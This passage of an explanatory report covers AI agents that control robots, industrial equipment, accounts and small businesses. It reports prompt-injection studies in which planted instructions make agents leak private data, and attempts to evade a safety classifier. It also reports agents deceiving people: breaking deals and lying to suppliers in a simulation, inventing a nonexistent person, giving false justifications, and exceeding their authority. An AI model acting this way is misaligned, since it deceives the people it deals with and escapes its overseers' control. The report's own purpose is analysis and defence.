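The models controlling the robot also missed some physical dangers. Before the researchers specified that the robot had wheels, models sent it down stairs. Afterwards they avoided stairs, but one model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them for a warning.

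Google tuned one of the models, Gemini ER 1.5, for reasoning about robots and physical spaces. It averaged 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the sample is too small to prove that the tuning lowered its score.

### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested the step of getting an unfamiliar robot to accept commands, which had already been done for the models in Butter-Bench. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had one day to make a commercial four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally without human steering.

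The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, compared with six for the team without it. The Claude team took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and the other team rejected the easiest one after reading incorrect claims online. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint.

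At one point, the Claude team commanded its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot's controller could keep it walking at the right speed, but the team had told it to go too far, and it headed for the table until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 three tries at the programming tasks. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. In 2025, the older Claude Opus 4.1 had been unable to do the tasks alone because it got stuck on the connection.

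| | Team without Claude | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks compared | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball on its own | No | No | No |

The speed-up is large, but these five tasks mostly involve writing software, which models do well. Fetching the ball requires the robot to push it gently, see where it rolls and correct the next push. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but could not control it well enough to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

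### Results depend on the controller

In a study Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman and colleagues compared several ways of connecting models to the same machines. Most of the tests were in simulation. When a model controlled motors directly, the researchers paused the simulation while the model ran, so those results are better than they would be in real time.

On kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, models that controlled a robot arm's movements themselves succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it had a small tool that let it move a marker over the camera image and find out which object was under it and how far away that object was.

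The researchers also paired language models with a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Every model did much better with the policy than alone. But on familiar tasks, the policy did even better without a language model supervising it, because the models often replaced good movements with worse ones. The strongest models helped on three new tasks that the policy could not complete by itself.

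The results for legged robots were similar. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor by controlling its joints or writing a program to do so. With a pretrained walking policy, models could steer a four-legged robot by choosing its speed and direction, and the best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks.

In tests on a real robot, the models made errors that the walking policy could not correct. Claude Opus 4.6 walked the robot into a bin it had judged to be out of the way, and the robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, while looking for a table, steered towards the table's reflection in a glass door. No model completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone.

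Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone will understate what it can do with a competent controller. A model that cannot keep a robot standing may still be able to direct one across a building if the manufacturer supplies the walking software. A robot arm fixed to a bench is even easier to control because it needs no balancing while the model is running.

### Reading from industrial systems and writing to them

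Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, for example in power stations, waterworks and factories. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published guidance on using AI there. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels:

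| Level | What it contains | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers for individual machines | Small predictive models that detect local faults |
| 2 and 3 | Systems that supervise a production line or a site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse data and improve workflows |

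Language models mostly work at the top level of a plant's systems, often on data copied from the plant. An agent might detect that a water pump has been vibrating more each week and draft a maintenance order. If the agent is wrong, a technician makes an unnecessary trip.

An agent with write access could instead change the pump's target pressure. The local controller would then adjust the motor to reach it, and a separate safety system might shut the pump down if the pressure became dangerous. But a pressure that is safe for the pipes can be too low to supply the top floor of a hospital, and neither system would necessarily treat that as a fault.

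### What the guidance allows

CISA's firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can be unreliable and invent false information. The agency also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop.

When AI changes how equipment runs, CISA recommends safety thresholds, independent sensors and points at which a person can intervene. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Plants also need a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and staff who still know how to run the equipment by hand. Staff may lose that skill if the AI usually does the work.

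CISA prefers systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An agent that receives only a copy of a pump's readings cannot change the pump's pressure, whatever the model outputs. This is stronger protection than a prompt telling the agent not to change the pressure, but it also prevents the quick adjustments that might make the agent worth using.

CISA's guidance is voluntary, including much of its practical detail, since each industry has its own safety procedures and timing requirements. It recommends testing AI on separate equipment before using it in a working plant, and logging the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines.

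In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released broader guidance on AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the partners, summarises the advice as introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agencies also call for human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as when an agent resets a system. Changing the pressure in a water main is not low-risk, so an operator who follows both documents will mostly use language models to read data and make recommendations.

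### Why machines lag behind payments and servers

Many machines have proprietary interfaces meant for the manufacturer's own software, unlike payment and cloud APIs, which are built for outside programs. CISA notes that older industrial equipment also often lacks standard data formats. Developers therefore have to write a connector for each model.

Opus 4.7 connected quickly to the robot dog, which suggests that this obstacle is shrinking. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that agents operated unfamiliar equipment in an isolated industrial test laboratory, so the obstacle is no longer a dependable security barrier either.

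Safety certification is likely to change more slowly. An engineer certifying a controller must establish how it behaves in defined conditions, including when a part fails. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, and their decisions are hard to trace. CISA says that AI systems may not meet the required safety standards and that current technical standards for AI are mostly aimed at office and business computing.

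Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. Railway could restore PocketOS's database from an off-site copy, but a backup can't repair a burst pipe or an injured hand. Learning by trial and error is therefore riskier with physical equipment, and it is also slower. A developer can test a payment agent on thousands of simulated orders overnight, while Berman and colleagues could run only a few trials on their real robot because they had to run them one at a time.

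Finally, machines controlled by AI agents often need a person nearby. People stopped the robot dog before it hit the table and stopped the other robot as it dragged the bin. Cloud laboratories also need staff to load and repair their robots. When the charging dock failed during early work on Butter-Bench, a person could have checked it in a minute, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeated the docking command and produced pages of melodramatic text about its situation while the battery ran down.

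Several of these difficulties don't arise in homes. Home Assistant already gives many brands of device a common interface, most mistakes with lights or heating do little harm, and a resident can usually work the switch by hand.

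## Permissions, spending limits and undoing an action

An agent that sends an email or deletes a server uses authority that a person or company has given it. That person or company can limit this authority in advance or ask to approve each action. If something still goes wrong, someone may be able to undo the action.

### Lending access without a password

Many online services lend access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account on another service without learning the password. Suppose a landlord wants an agent to email the tenants about a boiler inspection, and the agent connects to the mail service through an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a sequence like this:

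1. The agent's program sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply states the scope the program needs and how to find the login service.
2. The program opens the login service's page in the landlord's browser.
3. The landlord signs in and agrees to the access that the page lists.
4. The login service sends back a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token.
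5. The program attaches the token to every later request. The server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server, and that its scope covers the request.

If the agent later tries something outside that scope, the server identifies the missing scope and the program can send the landlord back to the login page. Access tokens usually expire quickly, but the login service may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens while the landlord is away. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that this suits agents that keep working long after the user's last message. With a refresh token, a single click can give an agent access for months.

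MCP makes this whole procedure optional. Servers that run on the user's own computer normally read a credential from its settings instead.

A scope often permits more than a task requires. Google offers one Gmail scope for sending email, another for reading, writing and sending it, and a third that also allows deleting it permanently, bypassing the trash. The landlord's agent needs only the sending scope, but no scope on Google's list limits who receives the emails or how many the agent sends. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of OAuth, because its scopes specify a type of operation but not the details of a particular task.

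### Forty tools for a two-tool job

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give an example from GitHub in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. A user asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code and records). The task needs two read-only tools. If the user connected the agent with a classic GitHub token that has the "repo" scope, it has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. If the user has access to 30 repositories, the agent has roughly 1,200 combinations of tool and repository available, but the task needs only two.

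Excess permissions matter when something goes wrong. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer type of token, limited to reading one repository, would have prevented this.

But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve another repository. People who are tired of adjusting permissions tend to grant broad ones. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists "full access" scopes among common mistakes. Yet if a server doesn't specify which scope a request needs, the same guidance tells the program to request every scope the server lists, leaving the user to decide at the login page which to grant.

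### When no permission is the smallest

Developers who want to grant as little as possible may find that there is no single right answer. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the tasks built from Microsoft's tables and 3% of those built from Google's, at least two permissions or sets of permissions were each just enough for the task, and neither contained the other.

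For example, either of two permissions lets an agent read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about damaged or leaked data.

Risk labels may not distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. For one Microsoft task, a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses in the API) has the same privilege level as one that reaches 11. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates don't measure how often working agents face such a choice.

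Agents also choose tools with more power than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios, and Parkinson and colleagues report that six of them picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. By contrast, the six models in Xu's study chose a minimal permission in 99% of 1,708 decisions when picking from a list. The models and tests differ, but one possible explanation is that a model can identify a minimal permission when asked to choose one, yet overlook it while working on something else.

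Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a reason to limit the permissions it holds. It would start with a few and borrow others for a limited time, paying from a budget for as long as it held them. Write permission might cost three times as much as read permission, and administrative control nine times as much.

The price would also rise as the agent approached the combination Willison warned about: untrusted content, private data and a way to send information out. An agent with one of these would pay 1.5 times the normal rate, and an agent with two would pay triple. The system would never grant the third. Giving back a permission would not reset this count, because private data the agent has already read may still be in the model's input. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well the scheme works.

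### Limits on money, speed and identity

Spending caps and rate limits restrict how much an agent can do with the permissions it has. Suppose an agent may make ten payments a minute of up to $5 each, and a fault makes it repeat a payment for eight hours. It would make 4,800 payments and spend up to $24,000. A limit of one payment a minute would reduce the maximum loss to $2,400, and a daily spending cap could hold it to $200 whatever the rate.

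Both limits work best against repetition. They do little when a single action causes the harm, as when one request deleted PocketOS's database.

Identity checks show which agent is calling and whom it works for. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity rather than an employee's. An administrator can then give the agent fewer permissions than the employee has, trace its actions in the logs, and block it without blocking the employee. Cloud laboratories similarly need to know who is behind an order. But an identity check cannot show that the user wanted a particular action.

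### When the instruction is not the user's

In a prompt injection, the agent's authority is real but the instruction comes from somebody else. Suppose a tenant replies to the landlord's email with hidden text telling the agent to send the other tenants' records to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it uses a valid token whose scope covers sending email, and the identity check correctly identifies it as the landlord's agent. Microsoft makes the same point about its invoice agent, which leaked financial records without exceeding its permissions.

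A language model receives the user's request and the tenant's email as text in the same input. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but this training doesn't always work.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran 2,000 test cases on nine models, using real MCP tools. Attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, from about 20% for Llama 3.1 8B to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Models that were better at completing the user's task tended to be more susceptible. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attack succeeds only if the model can carry out the planted instruction, so a model that is bad at using tools is also bad at following the attacker's instructions. There were exceptions, such as the two Qwen3 models, where attacks succeeded 27% of the time against the larger model and 47% against the smaller one.

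Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also did not reveal it in its final reply to the user.

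These rates are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 40.7%. Many attempts in the competition were people's early tries, and the attackers controlled one piece of content, such as an email, while Zhang and colleagues' attackers mostly controlled whole tools. The competition's attackers had some unrealistic advantages, though, such as seeing the agent's conversation.

A persistent attacker can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

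The competition gives little evidence that stronger models are easier to fool. Models with higher scores on a test of difficult science questions were slightly less susceptible, but with only 13 models the pattern could easily be due to chance. Among the three Claude models, the most capable was the most resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. However, a science test doesn't measure skill with tools, so Zhang and colleagues' explanation could still hold for models that are poorly trained to resist injection.

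A test from July 2026 also points to training and safeguards. The company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on several recent models, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With each company's automatic checks switched on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the checks, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its checks. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the result doesn't mean that attackers who adapt to a model would fail.

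### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what agents do with the authority they have. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, mostly around the start of 2026. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong and 10 meant possible substantial harm. It also rated how independently the agent was acting. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores:

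| Group of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions looked irreversible.

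Anthropic regards the 73% as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes inferred that a person was involved when nobody was. People were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Anthropic also can't tell whether an action was real. Some of the cryptocurrency trades may have been simulations, and several of the riskiest groups looked like security tests.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action is higher. If every task took 125 calls and ended with one email to a customer, every task would include an irreversible action, but only 0.8% of calls would be irreversible. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit and test a file dozens of times before it changes anything outside the developer's computer.

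### Approving without looking

A person asked to approve an agent's action should catch a planted instruction or a bad guess if they read the request. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

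The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing the prompts with "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so having them review those commands too would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

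Many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing individual commands by June 2026. Almost half of those who used it from the command line had written rules that let it run practically anything without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In the earlier study, Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which a developer can reverse, but it doesn't work for an email to a customer, because the email will already have been sent by the time the user interrupts.

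### Saving approval for serious actions

These results are a better reason to ask for approval less often than to stop asking. If 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 500 calls could ask about only the four that can't be undone. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions such as sharing data externally or changing accounts. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code.

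Asking less often may not be enough, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The content of the request may matter too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people read some requests. The prompt "Delete the live customer database and its backups" would probably get more attention than the equivalent command containing a long identifier.

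Software also has to identify the serious actions correctly. In the experiment, Anthropic's classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands. It initially missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements.

### Who can undo what

When a bad action gets through, the damage depends partly on whether somebody can reverse it:

| Action | Who can undo it | How fast | What remains |
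|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The shop, or the bank after a dispute | Days for a refund, often weeks for a dispute | Goods to return, and perhaps a disagreement over liability |
| Stablecoin transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back, though the issuer can sometimes freeze it | Seconds or minutes, if the recipient agrees | Often the whole loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Deleted data | Whoever holds a backup | Minutes to days | Gaps where data changed after the last backup |
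| Sent message | Usually nobody, though some services allow a brief recall | Seconds, before anyone reads it | Whatever the recipient has learned or done |
| Laboratory run | Staff, but only by cancelling before it starts | Hours or days to repeat it | Used materials and a bill |
| Physical movement | A person or controller, by moving the machine back | Often seconds | Any damage or injury |

An agent's user can often ask a bank to reverse a card payment or a hosting company to restore deleted data. To recover a stablecoin transfer, the user depends mainly on the recipient, who in a fraud is the thief. Circle and Tether, which issue the main stablecoins, can freeze tokens at an address and have often done so in cases of fraud and theft. But they have to act before the thief moves the tokens elsewhere, and freezing the tokens doesn't by itself return them to the user.

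Undoing an action also requires somebody to notice it in time. Most of the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply. A user who reads only that reply might not discover a deletion until the backups have expired.

Services can make some actions easier to reverse by delaying them. Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out a deletion, and an agent with Gmail's read, write and send scope can move messages to the trash but can't permanently delete them. These delays do little harm because deletions are rarely urgent. A two-day window for reversing payments would not suit a scraping service that charges a cent per page, because the service can't wait that long to find out whether it will keep the money.

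## Trials in which one agent can pay, write and hire

Tools are often more useful to an agent in combination. An agent with only a payment tool can buy from online shops. If it can also send email, it can commission a sign from a painter who has no online shop. If it can also hire someone for an hour, it can have them measure the shop window where the sign will go.

Suppose a shop's agent has all three tools and needs a sign. In shortened form, its calls and their results might look like this:

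```
search_web("sign painter, Hull")       -> three email addresses
hire_person("Measure window", £15)     -> 180 x 60 cm
send_email(painter, size and wording)  -> "£240, half in advance"
pay(painter, £120)                     -> paid
send_email(painter, "Deposit sent")    -> "I'll come on Thursday"
```

The agent pays for the measurement, which the painter needs to quote a price, and then pays a deposit so that the painter will do work that software can't. The agent could also pay for computing, for example by opening a cloud account for the shop's website.

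Mistakes also carry over from one call to the next. If the worker measures the wrong window, the painter makes a sign that doesn't fit, and the shop has already paid the deposit. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, the chain works about 77% of the time, unless the agent notices and corrects its errors. Researchers have tested agents by giving them a business to run, which takes many such chains.

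### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Andon Labs, which made Butter-Bench, set up the shop. It consisted of a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices, send emails and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Its instructions said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and that people at Andon Labs would restock the shop for an hourly fee.

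The customers and the goods were real, but the email tool could not reach anyone outside the trial. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a joke order for a tungsten cube led to a wave of orders for metal cubes, Claudius sold them for less than it had paid.

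It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

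### What procedures changed

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and changed much of the set-up. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), its December report on that phase, describes a remedy for most of the earlier failures:

| Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The stock list shows what each item cost | Prices usually left a profit |
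| Customers who might not pay | The agent can send payment links | It can collect the money before ordering |
| Hasty quotes | The agent must research price and delivery first | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| Too many discounts | A second agent acts as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes. The AI chief executive helped much less. It ran on the same model as Claudius and approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused.

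Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at the same time, so the trial can't show the effect of each one. Staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits whatever the model did.

Some of the remaining errors involved the law. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, a kind of deal that US law has banned since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a guard, less than California's minimum wage.

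Anthropic also kept Claudius from spending the money it collected, so a person had to make each purchase and could stop a bad order. The business earned its second-phase profits with this check in place.

Less friendly customers could still exploit the agent. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The sums were small throughout. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports just over $14,000 in total sales from seven vending machines, or about $2,000 each.

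### A shop with a credit card

Andon Labs soon found vending machines too easy, its co-founder Petersson (2026) explains in the talk *Vending-Bench*. In April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, internet access, a corporate credit card and $100,000.

Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two full-time workers. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, it told one of them that it was an AI only towards the end of the interview, which she found jarring. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

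The agent made mistakes with simple forms and schedules. TechStory reports that it selected Afghanistan from a menu while hiring a painter on TaskRabbit, and that it scheduled nobody for opening day and then had to email its employees in a hurry.

By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model. A clerk, Felix Carson, said it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. Luna repeatedly asked Carson to pick up a loose coaster that was in fact a built-in electrical cover. When it told him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored it to avoid leaving the shop unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

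Carson's discretion makes the agent look more capable than it is, because ignoring a bad instruction prevents its effect. Human help also made Luna look more capable in a management decision in August, when it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder, Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. An ordinary manager with two employees would probably have acted much sooner.

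### A café with too many gloves

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm that better shows how actions combine. The company gave an agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini, $21,000 and brief instructions to run the café profitably. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers. People made and served the coffee.

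The daily ordering went worse. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that old orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. In Project Vend, Claudius had a note-taking tool because of the same limit.

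Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that a barista told AFP the agent messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. He said the pay was good, and Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if it hadn't been.

Unlike the baristas, who had agreed to work at the cafe, the Swedish police had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The agent sent them an application for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street that it had invented. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* summarises Willison's objection to involving people without their consent. An agent that can fill in an official form can take up an official's time for almost nothing, even if the form makes no sense.

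The café made $5,700 in sales in its first few weeks, but less than $5,000 of its budget remained, partly because of set-up costs. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5. Gemini had accepted a customer's request for a 99% discount, and GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate. But when the team asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours, it answered that they were the best ones because the café had no sales at other times, even though the café had never been open then.

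Petersson reports that the café seemed to do better under GPT-5.5 than under Gemini, but the two models faced different conditions. Gemini managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café drew 50 to 80 customers a day in the spring, but by November it made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in or more, which reflects the lack of customers at least as much as the model's price.

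### Open goals in the AI Village

In the AI Village, a project by the organisation Sage, each agent has its own computer and internet access. The agents share a group chat that people can watch and sometimes join. The organisers set a goal or let the agents choose one.

In the first season, four agents raised $2,000 in 30 days for a charity of their choice, as Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap*. Their next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents worked for about two hours a day and spent weeks writing and emailing venues. They made the slides, a website and a sign-up form, and recruited a person to host the event. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park.

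The agents could produce all the digital material the event needed, but they depended on people to host it, attend it and donate. Visitors could also give advice in the chat, so it is hard to say how much the agents would have managed alone.

In 2026, twelve agents ran an anniversary campaign for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a post by one of the agents, reports $320 from 12 donors. That total is interim, and the organisers strictly prohibited the agents from unsolicited outreach to people, so it doesn't prove that newer agents were worse at fundraising than the first four.

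That rule protects strangers from unwanted messages, but it also takes away the most obvious way to find donors.

### Vending-Bench and real customers

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. In the second version, a model manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and its score is its average final bank balance over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, even the top models reach only a small fraction of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would earn.

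Newer models sometimes score lower. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, while the newer Opus 4.8 did much worse. Petersson attributes the drop to Anthropic removing some training in business skills. If so, the score partly reflects how much a model was trained in those skills and is a weak guide to general ability.

In another version, several models run competing vending machines and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 won a contest this summer with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The $63,000 estimate does not apply to this version, because rivals can undercut each other's prices.

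| Trial | Who supplies the difficulties | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench contest, 2026 | Simulated customers and suppliers, rival models | Claude Opus 5 ended the year with $11,182 |
| Project Vend, first phase | Real customers, Andon Labs as wholesaler | A loss after about a month |
| Project Vend, second phase | Real customers, with people making the purchases | Few loss-making weeks |
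| Andon Market | Real customers, staff and suppliers | $100,000 fell to $60,000 in five months |
| Stockholm café | Real customers, staff, suppliers and officials | Still unprofitable after seven months |

The contrast between the simulated profit and the real losses is only suggestive, because the businesses also differ in many other ways. A vending machine has no staff to pay, and Claude Opus 5 was not managing either shop when the shops made most of the losses that reporters counted.

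Simulations leave out less than they used to. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It still has no equivalent of the Anthropic employees who spent months inventing new tricks, or of customers who come once out of curiosity and never return. The model also doesn't have to identify objects from photographs, such as a coaster on the floor.

Simulation also makes the models' conduct harder to interpret. In the summer contest, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). That would be alarming in a real business, but in another run Claude Fable considered withholding a refund on the grounds that the customer was simulated and nobody would be harmed. Such a model may behave better towards real customers,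 or it may only be using the simulation as an excuse.

Andon Labs partly solves this by copying the history of a real business and continuing it in simulation. Petersson says that models given a real history are much less likely to treat the situation as simulated, especially in the first few turns. The company used this method after a listener asked a Gemini agent running a radio station for a song associated with Nazi marches and the agent played it. The researchers replayed the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Gemini's reasoning sometimes mentioned the song's history and the need for care before the agent played it anyway.

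### One shop and one café

Mona obtained a permit and Luna hired staff, so a current agent with the right tools can do each of these tasks at least once. The trials give little evidence of how often an agent would succeed, because there is only one of each business. They also lack a matching shop with a human manager, and many new cafés run by people lose money, so a loss doesn't show that an agent did worse than a person would have.

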